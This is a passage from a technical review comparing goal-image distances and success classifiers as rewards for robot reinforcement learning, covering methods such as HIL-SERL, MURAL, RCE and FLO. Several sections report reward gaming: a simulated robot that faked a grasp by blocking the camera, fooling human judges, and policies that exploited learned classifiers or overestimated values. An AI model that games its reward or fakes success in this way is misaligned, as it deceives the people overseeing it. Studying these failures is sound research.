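Singh and colleagues add that with a goal image, the robot would always have used the same slot, wherever it started. The distance formula predicts this, but they didn't train such a policy. They also don't say how often the robot chose the nearest slot in the ten trials. The experiment does show that one classifier can reward different outcomes and leave the choice between them to the robot. RAQ, with 75 answers, failed all ten trials on this task, so the labels alone were not enough.

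### Picking the best outcome so far

Asking a person whether the robot succeeded helps little while the answer is always "no". The person could instead say which of several failures came closest. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of answer. In its real-robot experiment, the person saw the final images of the ten latest attempts next to the current goal, and typed the number of the image closest to what they wanted. That image became the new goal.

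The reward is a distance to this goal, measured in time steps. A network $d$ learns it from the robot's own attempts. If the robot was in state $s_i$ at step $i$ and in $s_j$ at a later step $j$ of the same attempt, the correct answer for that pair is $j-i$, and training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(d(s_i,s_j)-(j-i)\big)^2\right]$$

The reward in state $s$ is then $-d(s,g)$, where $g$ is the chosen image. This also replaces latent distance with a learned estimate of the time to the goal, and the estimate needs no labels.

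The learned distance is biased because the training pairs come only from attempts that reached the second state. Suppose a risky route leads to the goal in two steps but often ends in a dead end, and a safe route takes three steps. The learned distance along the risky route is 2, however rarely it works. A robot that moved to the state with the smallest distance would always take the risk. Hartikainen and colleagues therefore have the policy minimise the sum of the distances over the whole attempt, so that a dead end far from the goal adds to the sum at every later step. In a simulated test, the simpler rule failed to learn the task even though nothing in the task was random, and they say they don't fully understand why.

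The robot starts each attempt by heading for the chosen goal and acts at random for the last tenth of it. Some of these random movements take it a little past the goal, and the person can pick one of those outcomes as the next goal.

Hartikainen and colleagues tested this on a nine-jointed robot hand that had to learn to turn a valve 180 degrees from 32-by-32-pixel images. The person answered 10 questions in the first four hours of an eight-hour run. The hand learned the task about as well as it did with a hand-tuned reward based on the true angle, and about as well as with VICE given 20 photographs of the completed task. Hartikainen and colleagues note that picking an image takes only a key press, while taking the photographs requires someone to set up the scene.

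The valve task suits the method because a valve turned by 90 degrees is visibly closer to the goal than one turned by 45, so the robot learns something from every answer. On the bookshelf task, the method would amount to using a single goal image, with the same drawbacks.

Comparisons between clips can also guide an agent that hasn't succeeded yet, but they have needed more answers. Christiano and colleagues gathered feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and trained new behaviours in simulation with about an hour of a person's time. According to Singh and colleagues, this still took around a thousand questions and tens of millions of steps, and comparing two clips is hard at the start, when both may be equally bad. In simulated tests by Hartikainen and colleagues, 100 picks gave better results than 750 comparisons on two of the three walking and running tasks for which they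 planned full results. These tests favour their method somewhat, because it used a more data-efficient learning algorithm, and a program answered the questions instead of a person.

### Labelling before training, steering during it

In more recent robot systems, a person does most of the labelling before training starts. The best known is HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. For each task, an operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse and presses a button when the job is done. Images recorded at that moment count as successes and all others as failures. This typically gives 200 positives and 1,000 negatives in about five minutes. A small network on top of a pre-trained image encoder learns to tell the two apart, and it gives the robot a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

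The classifiers reach 95% to 99% accuracy on test images. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always answered "no" would be right on 83% of a set with these proportions. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed successes from rewarded failures. On 1,200 such images, 95% accuracy means 60 mistakes, which could all be of either kind. For some tasks, the operators recorded extra images to target both kinds of error.

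Even with a fixed classifier, HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on tasks such as inserting a memory module, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. The operator also gave 20 to 30 demonstrations and took over during practice whenever the robot got stuck or headed for trouble. I suspect these interventions also protect the classifier, because a robot that someone keeps steering back towards the slot has few chances to discover an odd pose that scores as success. The person in HIL-SERL mostly corrects the robot's behaviour rather than the reward, which is what the person corrects in RAQ.

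*PAKT* keeps this recipe but lets the operator guide the arm by hand. Its classifiers learn from about 4,500 images per task, nearly four times as many, including the near misses described earlier. In 100 test runs per task, PAKT succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 85% to 100% for HIL-SERL in the same laboratory. PAKT's motor control probably explains the difference, since a hybrid that combined it with HIL-SERL's 3D mouse did about as well as PAKT. The classifier doesn't explain it, because both systems used the same kind. One operator did all the work, and only the memory task had repeated training runs.

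A classifier frozen before training can't adapt when the scene changes, so EvoHIL, the system of Zhang and colleagues, keeps updating it from the operator's confirmations. After a change in lighting, the updated classifier came to agree with the operator again, while a frozen one remained poorly aligned. As safeguards, EvoHIL requires each new version to pass a test on held-out images before use, keeps its outputs close to those of the original, and blends it in gradually. But EvoHIL never revises a reward once it is stored, so a false positive can keep misleading the policy for as long as it stays in the buffer, even after the classifier has been corrected, which can't happen in RAQ.

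HIL-SERL dropped the classifier for one task, in which the robot knocks a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Instead, a person judged every attempt. Each attempt lasts only 20 steps, so 10,000 steps of practice required about 500 labels over an hour and a quarter. Labelling every attempt is feasible when attempts are this short and somebody has to rebuild the tower anyway, and it leaves the robot no classifier to exploit.

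The methods ask for quite different kinds of work:

| Method | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ | 80 success examples | 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers |
| Dynamical distance learning, valve task | Nothing | 10 picks from 11 images |
| HIL-SERL | About 1,200 labelled images, 20 to 30 demonstrations | Taking over when the robot struggles |
| HIL-SERL, Jenga task | 30 demonstrations | A verdict on each of about 500 attempts |
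| PAKT | About 4,500 labelled images, 20 demonstrations | Taking over when the robot struggles |

The success rates can't be compared across the rows because the tasks are so different. Someone who can't operate a robot arm could do the work in the first two rows, but couldn't give the demonstrations the other rows require.

### When the person is wrong

All of this assumes that the person's labels are right, but a person who sees only a flat camera image can misjudge depth. The best-known case is a simulated robot that OpenAI described in 2017 in connection with its work on human preferences. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people who judged the clips rewarded this.

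From a single camera, it is hard to see whether a gripper is around a ball or in front of it. Suppose the camera is one metre from the ball and the gripper is 5 cm in front of the ball. The gripper then looks about 5% larger than it would around the ball, a difference of half a pixel if it is 10 pixels wide in the image. A second camera at the side would show the gap.

RAQ's query rule makes such errors more likely because it selects the failures that look most like success. The person also can't check the table, because the image may be several minutes old and the robot has moved since then. An operator who presses a button while standing next to the robot, as in HIL-SERL, can walk around and look. But the classifier still gets only the camera images, so two images that look the same may have different labels. Most classifiers in HIL-SERL use two or three camera views, but those for the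 USB plug, the handover between two arms and the pan use one.

The damage from a wrong "yes" depends on the method. In RAQ, the fake grasp becomes a permanent success example, and the robot can repeat it at every attempt. Nothing contradicts the label unless the program later shows a similar image and the person answers differently. A single wrong answer does less damage in VICE-RAQ. One wrong image next to 80 correct ones makes up 1.2% of the success examples, and if the robot spends 60% of its time faking, the ideal score of the fake grasp drops to about 0.02. This protection weakens if the person is fooled every time. With 20 wrong answers, the fake makes up a fifth of the examples, and a policy that matches the examples will fake a fifth of the time. In dynamical distance learning, a bad pick lasts only until the next question, as long as a better image is available and the person notices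 it.

Preference methods make a specific assumption about human error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, gives the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 0:

$$P(1\succ 0)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the total rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 3, the person picks the better clip 73% of the time. The formula allows for slips, which become rarer as the gap between the clips grows. It has no room for a person who prefers the fake grasp every time, and training will conclude that the fake deserves more reward. *B-Pref* warns that a systematic bias of this kind can lead to poor results.

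Operators also make timing mistakes. They may confirm a success a moment late or forget to, which adds to EvoHIL's bias towards rejection. The classifier can add to this bias by detecting a success before the operator reacts. The robot then gets its reward and the attempt ends, but the image still counts as a negative. As the classifier improves, more of the successes it correctly detects may become negative training examples.

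## Whether the reward guides the agent before it succeeds

A robot that starts with random movements can practise for a long time before its first success. Until then, it can learn only from differences in reward between failed attempts. Reward shaping creates these differences by giving rewards that rise on the way to success. Goal-image distances and success classifiers can both provide such rewards. However, a distance changes almost everywhere and can lead the agent into a dead end, while a well-trained classifier may give every failure the same score.

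### Dead ends and flat rewards

Suppose an agent stands against a wall, with the goal one metre away on the other side. The wall ends two metres to the agent's right. The agent could walk to the end of the wall in four steps and from there to the goal in another four. This is its straight-line distance to the goal on the way:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
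| Distance in metres | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 2.24 | 1.68 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0 |

The reward is the negative of this distance, so it falls for four steps and doesn't exceed its starting value until step 7. A planner that scores end points has to look at least seven steps ahead to choose the detour.

The distance still ranks the detour above staying at the wall in any episode of at least ten steps, because the distances along the detour add up to about 9.9, while an agent that stays at the wall loses 1 per step. But an agent that has never reached the goal will tend to stay at the wall, for the same reason that the arm in the shelf example tends to stay at rest.

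An ideal success classifier doesn't guide the agent before it succeeds. It gives a score of 0 to any state that occurs only among the negatives, whether the mug is two centimetres from the coaster or a metre away. The reward can rise as the mug gets closer only because a real network fits the data imperfectly, and its scores usually change gradually between the successes and failures in its training data.

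*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a maze in which the agent starts at the top left and the success examples lie at the bottom right. A classifier trained until it fitted the data gave almost no reward outside the goal area. Stopping the training early or penalising large network weights produced a smoother reward, but its peaks were in the wrong places.

Using the logarithm of the score as the reward helps a little. Scores of 0.0001 and 0.001 are both close to 0, but their logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, a clear difference for the agent to learn from. According to Singh and colleagues, the log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, which may be why VICE beat the true binary reward on two tasks. But the logarithm keeps the scores in the same order, so if the classifier gives the higher score to the worse failure, the logarithm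 magnifies that mistake too.

### Training on blended images

Singh and colleagues tried to make the scores change more gradually with a technique called mixup. It blends random pairs of training images, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde s=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The program draws $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution, so it lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, all values are equally likely, and a higher $\alpha$ makes even blends more likely. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, $s_i$ shows the mug on the coaster, and $s_j$ shows it at the far end of the table. The blend looks like a double exposure, with a fairly solid mug on the coaster and a faint one at the far end, and its label is 0.7. If half the training images are successes, about half the pairs combine a success with a failure, so the classifier trains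 on many labels between 0 and 1.

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, so that its output changes in proportion as the pixels change from one image to the other. This discourages sudden jumps in the score, but it adds no information about which failures are closer to success. The camera won't record such blends during practice, and a photograph of a mug halfway to the coaster isn't a blend of one photograph of the mug at its starting point and another of it on the coaster.

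In simulation, Singh and colleagues compared training with mixup ($\alpha=1$) to training without it. Mixup greatly improved performance on door opening and ball picking but slightly reduced it on pushing. They don't give figures or explain the difference. Mixup may have been least necessary for pushing, since VICE and VICE-RAQ solved that task in every run. Singh and colleagues also suspect that smoother rewards partly explain why the real arm learned in a few hours, but they report no training runs on that arm without mixup.

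### Scoring a state by how well each label fits

Li and colleagues changed how the program computes the score. An ordinary classifier that has seen thousands of failures and few successes will tend to reject unfamiliar states, including states on the way to the goal. Their alternative, conditional normalised maximum likelihood, tests how easily the classifier could have learned either label for a state:

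1. Add the state to the training data with the label "success", retrain the classifier, and record the probability $p_1$ that it now gives to success.
2. Add the state with the label "not success" instead, retrain, and record the probability $p_0$ that it now gives to failure.
3. Use $p_1/(p_1+p_0)$ as the reward.

If the state is unlike anything in the data, the network can fit either label, so $p_1$ and $p_0$ are both high and the reward is close to one half. If the state is surrounded by known failures, the network can't easily fit the label "success" there, so the reward is close to 0.

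The calculation is exact for a classifier that stores a separate probability for each state, like a table. Suppose a state occurs $G$ times among the success examples and the agent has visited it $N$ times, with each visit counted as a failure. Adding one more success raises the share of successes to $(G+1)/(N+G+1)$. Adding one more failure instead makes the share of failures $(N+1)/(N+G+1)$. The reward is therefore

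$$\frac{G+1}{(G+1)+(N+1)}=\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}$$

Compare this with an ordinary classifier, which would simply use the share of successes:

| State | $G$ | $N$ | Ordinary score | MURAL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to both sets | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1/2 |
| Failure, visited often | 0 | 98 | 0 | 1/100 |
| Success, not yet reached | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Success, visited often | 10 | 98 | 0.09 | 1/10 |

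For states outside the success examples, MURAL's reward is $1/(N+2)$, where $N$ is the number of earlier visits, which amounts to a bonus for rarely visited states. The odd arm pose that Singh's pushing classifier misclassified as success would earn 1/2 on the first visit but only 1/100 after 98 visits. MURAL thus lets the agent exploit the classifier briefly so that it will explore. This does little harm in a simulator, but on a real arm every strange pose takes time and could break something.

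The table also shows a known weakness of negative mining. After 98 visits, the success state gives less reward than an unseen state, so the agent would leave it to look for new ones. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing equal numbers of success examples and visited states, 1,024 of each, whenever they compute the reward. If all the success examples were the same state, that state's reward could never fall below 1,025/2,050, or one half, however often the agent visited it. The protection is weaker if the examples cover many states and the agent keeps returning to one of them.

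Unlike the table, a neural network gives similar scores to similar states. A new state near the success examples gets a score above one half because the label "not success" is hard to fit there, so the reward rises towards the goal. In the ball-picking task, MURAL's reward rose smoothly towards the ball's average position in the success examples, at heights the robot had never reached. The ordinary classifier had a sharp boundary instead.

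Retraining a network twice for every state is too slow. Li and colleagues measured 15 to 21 seconds per state, so a 1,000-step training round in a maze would take more than four hours. They therefore used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a single small update comes close to full retraining. This reduced the time to about 0.009 seconds per state and the training round to 39 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

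### How MURAL performed

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, with 150 success examples for each task and five training runs per method. The agent had to navigate a zigzag maze and a spiral maze, push a puck, open a door, lift a ball, walk through a maze on four legs, and move an object across a table with a 16-jointed hand. In the spiral maze, as in the wall example, an agent behind the inner wall is close to the goal in a straight line but far from it along the path.

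Li and colleagues compared MURAL with most of the alternatives: VICE alone, VICE with a bonus for unfamiliar states, dynamical distance learning with the true goal state, two methods that explore without regard to the task, a true binary reward, and a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance. MURAL learned faster than VICE and dynamical distance learning and often ended with a higher success rate. It did about as well as the straight-line distance reward or better. With several of the other methods, the agent got closer to the goal but didn't succeed because it was stuck behind an obstacle.

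This comparison is fairly convincing for VICE, because Li and colleagues tuned it and included mixup among the settings they tried. To find out why MURAL worked better, they also removed parts of it:

- When they dropped the success examples from MURAL's calculation and added the remaining novelty bonus to an ordinary classifier's reward, performance was poor. Novelty alone therefore doesn't explain the result.
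- When they took the single update without first learning good starting weights, performance was much worse.
- When they divided the zigzag maze into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer looked similar, MURAL still solved most runs but did less well than in the normal maze. VICE failed to solve it.

In a two-armed variant of the maze, Li and colleagues provided five success examples on the left and hid five rewarding places on the right, closer to the start. MURAL explored both sides and settled on the right, while VICE headed left and got stuck. Exploration can make up for an incomplete set of examples, but here it did so only because the environment gave a true reward in the hidden places, and someone who has only photographs can't provide that reward.

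These classifiers all received state variables instead of images. In six tasks, they received the full list, including variables such as the positions of the gripper and the ball. In the hand task, they received only the object's position, so Li and colleagues had already removed the variables the classifier should ignore. States with similar coordinates are usually only a few steps apart, but states that look similar in images may not be. In the analysis of its exploration, MURAL also visited about 70% of the state space, and no robot could visit that share of the possible arrangements of a kitchen table. *MURAL* leaves real-world tasks to future work.

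### Predicting success instead of rewarding it

A flat reward is less of a problem if the agent has another way to learn which unsuccessful states lead to success. In most reinforcement learning, a value network provides this information by estimating how much reward will follow an action. Eysenbach and colleagues removed the separate reward and trained the value network directly on the success examples. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to predict whether success will follow action $a$ in state $s$.

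The difficulty is that nobody has labelled the agent's states with what happens later. RCE fills this gap with the classifier's own prediction one step ahead. Let $w$ be the odds $C/(1-C)$ for the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take there, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. A step from the agent's practice then contributes

$$\gamma w\log C+\log(1-C)$$

to the quantity that training maximises. The second term pushes the prediction down, as for any negative, and the first pushes it up in proportion to the odds at the next state. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\gamma w/C=1/(1-C)$, so the target for the prediction is

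$$y=\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}$$

The odds of this target are $\gamma w$, so each step away from success multiplies the odds by $\gamma$. A separate term, with weight $1-\gamma$, pushes the predictions for the success examples towards 1. As before, $p$ is a state's share of the success examples and $q$ is its share of the agent's data. Together, the two parts give odds of $(1-\gamma)\,p/q+\gamma w$.

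In the earlier example, one state makes up 20% of the success examples and 5% of the agent's states, so $p/q$ is 4. If the agent stays there once it arrives, the odds satisfy $w=(1-\gamma)\cdot 4+\gamma w$, which gives $w=4$ and a prediction of 0.8. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target one step earlier is 3.96/4.96, or about 0.798. It is about 0.71 fifty steps before success and about 0.35 at 200 steps. The prediction therefore rises steadily along a route that leads to success. It also reflects walls, because the steps are movements the agent actually made.

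As with an ordinary success classifier, the odds are at best proportional to a probability, here the discounted probability of future success. Eysenbach and colleagues report that the predictions are poorly calibrated in practice, although the policies are good.

When the classifier is a table, RCE's updates provably match those of ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward proportional to each state's probability of success. So RCE doesn't extract more information from the photographs. Its practical advantage probably comes early in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a binary reward, the value network has no positive examples to train on until the agent succeeds. RCE trains it on finished jobs from the first update, so nearby states may score higher before the agent has reached any of them. This doesn't help much if the agent starts far from anything that looks like success.

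Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven tasks with state variables and 200 success examples each. RCE did better than every comparison method, including Xu and Denil's positive-unlabelled method and VICE. It solved bin picking and hammering, where none of the others made progress. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) came closest to RCE overall. It also trains the value network directly, but gives a reward of 1 to the success examples and 0 to the agent's own states.

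They then ran three simulated tasks with images:

| Task | RCE | Comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a puck in a random position | Solved | Some progress, but slower |
| Reach an object of random size | Solved | Some progress, but slower |
| Clear an object off the table | Progress | No progress |

The object's random size matters when choosing between a goal image and success examples. The size changes between attempts and the robot can't control it, so the robot can't reproduce any of the pictures it was given. The distance to any one picture would always include a difference that the robot can't remove. RCE still succeeded at reaching, which suggests that it had learned what the successes have in common. But reaching is mechanically easy, and all the methods, including RCE, struggled with image versions of the harder tasks.

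### Later methods for learning from success examples

RCE needs practice, which is expensive on a real robot. LAEO, a method from *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023), learns from existing recordings instead. A network learns to distinguish states that came later in the same recording from states picked at random. Its output indicates how many times more common a state is after a particular action than in the recordings overall. LAEO averages this ratio over all the success examples to get the value of the action.

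Suppose that, on the bookshelf, moving left makes a book in the left slot six times as likely as usual and a book in the right slot impossible. With one success photograph for each slot, the average ratio is 3. Stopping between the slots might leave both outcomes as likely as usual, for an average of 1. Moving left therefore scores higher, and the robot is not penalized for being unable to fill both slots at once. However, if nine out of ten photographs showed the right slot, the average for moving left would drop to 0.6, below the average for stopping between the slots.

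LAEO has features of both distances and classifiers. Hatch and colleagues point out that its values depend on distances to all the success examples in a learned latent space, where an action is close to the states it tends to lead to. With a single success example, it becomes a method for reaching one goal state. On four manipulation tasks with state variables and two with images, it did better than methods with a learned reward. However, its predictions describe the behaviour in the recordings, and it improves on that behaviour only once, so it may miss the best policy. For example, if nobody in the recordings walked round the wall, LAEO has little basis for choosing that route.

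*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) addresses how an agent finds its first success. In its method, VPACE, the person also provides examples of simple steps such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. The agent learns a policy for each step and switches between the policies during practice, and every policy learns from all the experience collected. An agent that has practised grasping and lifting is much more likely to stack a block by accident than one that moves at random.

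The more varied experience led the value network to overestimate unfamiliar states. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying in a success state forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, and no state should be worth more. Without a safeguard, the network gave values above 100 to states such as holding two blocks at once, and the policy learned to reach those states instead of the goal. This resembles classifier exploitation, except that the error is in the value network. VPACE penalises any value above the average value of the success examples, which removed the overestimates.

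Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks and two real ones. It learned to open a real drawer in about 100 minutes and a real door in about 200, while SQIL on its own learned neither. A person collected all the examples for these tasks in less than a minute, 50 for the main task and 50 for each simple step. In simulation, cutting the examples from 200 to 10 per task clearly hurt performance on inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance. With 10 examples, VPACE still beat the other methods at unstacking and restacking blocks.

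A true binary reward failed on both tasks, even when the agent had the same simple steps to practise. Adding full demonstrations to the success examples lowered peak performance. Ablett and colleagues suspect that the agent then gets as much reward for intermediate states as for finished ones. RCE also failed when Eysenbach and colleagues gave it full demonstrations, so the success examples should probably show only finished tasks.

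In Ablett and colleagues' experiments, SQIL almost always beat RCE, the reverse of the earlier result. The original RCE code did no better in their tests than their own version. The ranking apparently depends on implementation details, so I would put more weight on what RCE and SQIL share, which is training the value network directly on success examples. It also remains unclear how well VPACE would work with camera images, because it received object positions instead, and on the real robot these came from printed markers.

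More recently, Tsao and colleagues start from a binary outcome reward and add a bonus for staying close to earlier successful attempts and away from failed ones. They prove that in a deterministic environment the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, and they report much faster learning on real robots, where that assumption doesn't hold exactly. The bonus needs successful attempts to compare with, so it speeds up learning only after the first successes.

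## Experiments that compare the two rewards

Few experiments test goal-image distances and success classifiers under the same conditions. Singh and colleagues, for example, didn't use a goal image to train a robot for the bookshelf task. Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison, giving their classifier and two distance rewards the same five pictures of a finished task. They call their method few-shot learning of objectives (FLO).

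### Learning a new task from five pictures

A classifier that trains only on success examples can get every answer right by accepting everything. Normally the person has to supply negatives too, which Xie and colleagues consider slow and unnatural for most people. FLO needs no negatives for a new task because its classifier has practised on many earlier tasks how to generalise from successes alone. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. The earlier tasks come with labelled successes and failures, and training repeats four steps:

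1. Pick one of the earlier tasks and draw a few of its success examples.
2. Adjust the classifier's weights slightly, so that it gives these examples higher scores.
3. Test the adjusted classifier on other images from the same task, including failures.
4. Change the weights from before step 2 so that the adjusted classifier would have done better in the test.

In step 2, the weights move from $\theta$ to

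$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{k}\log f(o_k;\theta)$$

where $f(o_k;\theta)$ is the score for success example $o_k$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Step 4 then reduces the errors that the classifier makes with the weights $\theta'$, summed over all the earlier tasks. For a new task, the program carries out only step 2, with the person's five pictures.

The initial weights therefore have to contain whatever the tasks have in common. In the arrangement tasks, the arm is in a random place in every picture, so a classifier that relied on the arm's position would do badly in step 3. The five pictures only have to show which arrangement the person wants. The method should work well for tasks that resemble the earlier ones, but there is little reason to expect it to work for others.

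Xie and colleagues tested FLO in three settings, each with its own training data:

| Setting | Earlier tasks | Different images | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging objects, real arm | 122 | 5,490 | 20 tasks |
| Shaping a rope, simulated | 360 | 11,800 | 30 tasks |
| Finding an object, simulated | 100 | 10,200 | 9 tasks, 5 trials each |

For the arrangement images, someone had to place the objects and label the results. For the rope, a program made random movements until part of the rope had shifted by more than 10 cm, then used the resulting shape as a task. It produced success examples by moving the rope around the table, recolouring it and bending it slightly. Most of the failure examples were success examples for other shapes.

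### Arranging objects on a real arm

In the experiment on the real arm, the robot had to push one object into a certain position relative to another, for example a fork to the right of a plate. It used the same planner, which scores predicted videos, with all three rewards. The 20 tasks involved 10 pairs of objects that had not appeared in the classifier's training images. According to Ebert and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, a task counted as done if more than half of the object was in the correct position relative to the other.

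The classifier succeeded substantially more often than pixel distance and latent distance. Xie and colleagues show the success rates in a bar chart, but two of their statements allow a rough estimate of FLO's rate on single arrangement tasks. They attribute about half of the failures to the planner and its predictions, and conclude that the planner could complete at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable reward. If the planner caused 15% of the tasks to fail, and those were half of all failures, FLO succeeded in roughly 70%. With 20 tasks, that would be 14 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%.

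The videos on UC Berkeley's project page show in more detail how the distance rewards failed. In one task, the arm pushed a blue bowl to its position in the example picture, but the arrangement was wrong because the other object was somewhere else. In another, the planner with pixel distance moved the arm to its position in the picture and happened to push the object into place on the way. When other objects lay on the table, the planner with latent distance matched the arm's position and ignored the objects.

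If the encoder left out the arm, the agent would no longer be mistakenly rewarded for matching the arm in the goal image, but it would still be mistakenly rewarded for putting the bowl in the same spot as in that image. To recognise "left of the plate" wherever the plate is, the reward has to depend on the bowl's position relative to the plate.

FLO failed most often when unfamiliar objects lay on the table, even though about a third of its training images contained such distractors. Xie and colleagues also tried two arrangements in a row. The person supplied five pictures for each, and the planner worked on one arrangement until its classifier classified it as complete, then moved on to the other. A false positive does more harm here, because the robot leaves the arrangement unfinished and doesn't return to it.

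### Shaping a rope and finding an object

In the rope experiment, a simulated gripper had to form a string of pearls into a given shape. Xie and colleagues measured the error by shifting the finished rope and the target so that their centres coincided, then averaging the distance between corresponding pearls. They also trained policies directly on this measure, which they call the oracle. These are the median errors over the 30 tasks, with the range of the middle half of the tasks:

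| Reward | Median error | Middle half of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Latent distance (autoencoder) | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| FLO | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| Oracle | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

In Xie and colleagues' table, the median error with pixel distance is twice FLO's and nearly as large as with the autoencoder. Only a quarter of the tasks had an error of 0.34 or less with pixel distance, compared with three quarters with FLO. These results don't really support their claim that pixel distance is a reasonably good measure for these tasks, which they say is unsurprising because the simulated images are clean and the background never changes.

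In most of the tasks where FLO's policy did badly, it still earned a high reward, so it was exploiting the classifier. FLO adapts its classifier once per task and doesn't update it while the agent learns. Xie and colleagues suggest adding negative mining, as in VICE, but with only five success examples, the updated classifier might memorise them.

In the third experiment, an agent in VizDoom, a simulated first-person 3D environment, had to find a particular object in a room with several objects. The policy received the agent's position and orientation, and the reward rule scored what the agent saw. A person judged the trials because Xie and colleagues found it hard to write a measure of success. A trial counted as a success if the object was in the lower third of the agent's view at any point.

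FLO succeeded in 77.8% of the 45 trials, compared with 44.0% for latent distance and 33.0% for pixel distance, which presumably means 35, 20 and 15 successes. If the trials were independent, the gap between FLO and latent distance would be 33 points, give or take about 19. The uncertainty is larger than that because there were only nine tasks, and the five trials of each task shared the same reward. FLO's training data included the target objects, although not in these combinations.

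### What the comparison held equal

The number of pictures for the new task can't explain FLO's lead, because the distance rewards used the nearest of the same five.

A more serious concern is that FLO's classifier had labels from earlier tasks and the autoencoder did not. The autoencoder trained on the same images, but it only learned to reproduce them and was never told which ones showed the same task completed in different ways. For the arrangement tasks, FLO had about 25 successes and 45 failures for each of 122 tasks, or roughly 8,500 labels (some images served several tasks). This much labeling makes sense if the robot will later have to learn many new arrangements, but not if it has to learn just one.

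Those labels could also have improved the distance reward, by training an encoder to place two successes at the same task close together and a success and a failure far apart. The distance to the nearest of the five pictures would then ignore much of what varies between successes. Xie and colleagues did not test such a distance, so we can't tell whether FLO did better because it was a classifier or because it had learned from labels. They also did not test an ordinary classifier trained only on the new task, which would have shown how much the earlier tasks helped.

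The autoencoder was also weak by current standards, since it compressed each image to only 50 numbers and was trained on a few thousand images. A modern encoder would probably have represented the bowl and the fork better. But if it also encodes their positions on the table, the arm can still push the bowl to the wrong place for the same reason.

Finally, the tasks suited a classifier. Depending on the task, the person cared only about the relative position of two objects, the shape of a rope regardless of its colour and position, or being near an object from any side. These are realistic goals, but we can't tell from the results how the rewards would compare if the person wanted the exact scene in the goal image.

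### Clicking on a point instead

Ebert and colleagues used the same kind of planner with three ways of specifying a goal. A person could click on a point and its destination, add a goal image with the destination marked in it, or provide success examples for a FLO classifier.

A planner that uses a clicked point has to locate that point each time it replans. If it relies only on its own predictions, the errors build up. Ebert and colleagues therefore trained a registration network, which estimates how far each pixel has moved between two images. It compares the current view with the starting image and, if there is one, with the goal image. The comparison with the starting image is usually more reliable near the start of the task, and the comparison with the goal image near the end.

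The program doesn't know which estimate is right, so it checks how well the colours match at the point. It weights each estimate by

$$\lambda_i=\frac{1/e_i}{\sum_j 1/e_j}$$

where $e_i$ is the colour error. If the error is 0.4 for the starting image and 0.1 for the goal image, the estimates get weights of 0.2 and 0.8. This can go wrong if another object has the same colour.

In 20 pushes over 30 cm, the planner succeeded 66% of the time with the registration network, 45% with a standard tracking program, and 20% when it relied on its own predictions. In 15 pushes over 15 cm, each of the three versions succeeded 83% of the time.

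Unlike in a distance reward, the goal image here only helps the program find the chosen point. This method requires more work from the person, who has to produce the image and mark the point in it.

Ebert and colleagues recommend clicked points for moving an object to an exact place, especially on a cluttered table. They recommend the classifier for tasks where the absolute position doesn't matter, such as putting a cup in front of a plate wherever the plate is. This advice seems sensible, but they did not test it directly, because they left clicked points out of the classifier experiment on the grounds that a click specifies a different kind of task. Their comparison of the classifier with pixel and latent distance appears to be the one from Xie and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

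### Scoring images that nobody photographed

FLO's classifier was trained on real photographs, but during planning it scored images from the video-prediction model. These images may contain smeared objects or impossible events. No training example looks like this, so the classifier's scores for them may be arbitrary.

The planner makes this worse by searching for high scores. Suppose it considers 200 plans that would all fail, and each has a 0.5% chance of producing an image that the classifier wrongly accepts. If these errors were independent, the classifier would accept at least one plan in 63% of searches ($1-0.995^{200}$), and the planner would choose it.

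A distance reward also scores predicted images, so it gives a bad plan a high reward if the predicted image shows the goal. But the distance is near zero only if the predicted image resembles the goal image. A classifier can fail in more ways, because the images it wrongly scores as successes might not resemble any of the success examples.

Xie and colleagues attributed a failure to the planner when the plan looked successful in the predicted video but failed in reality. The planner's half of the failures could include cases where the classifier accepted a predicted image that showed no success. The classifier may therefore have caused more than half of the failures.

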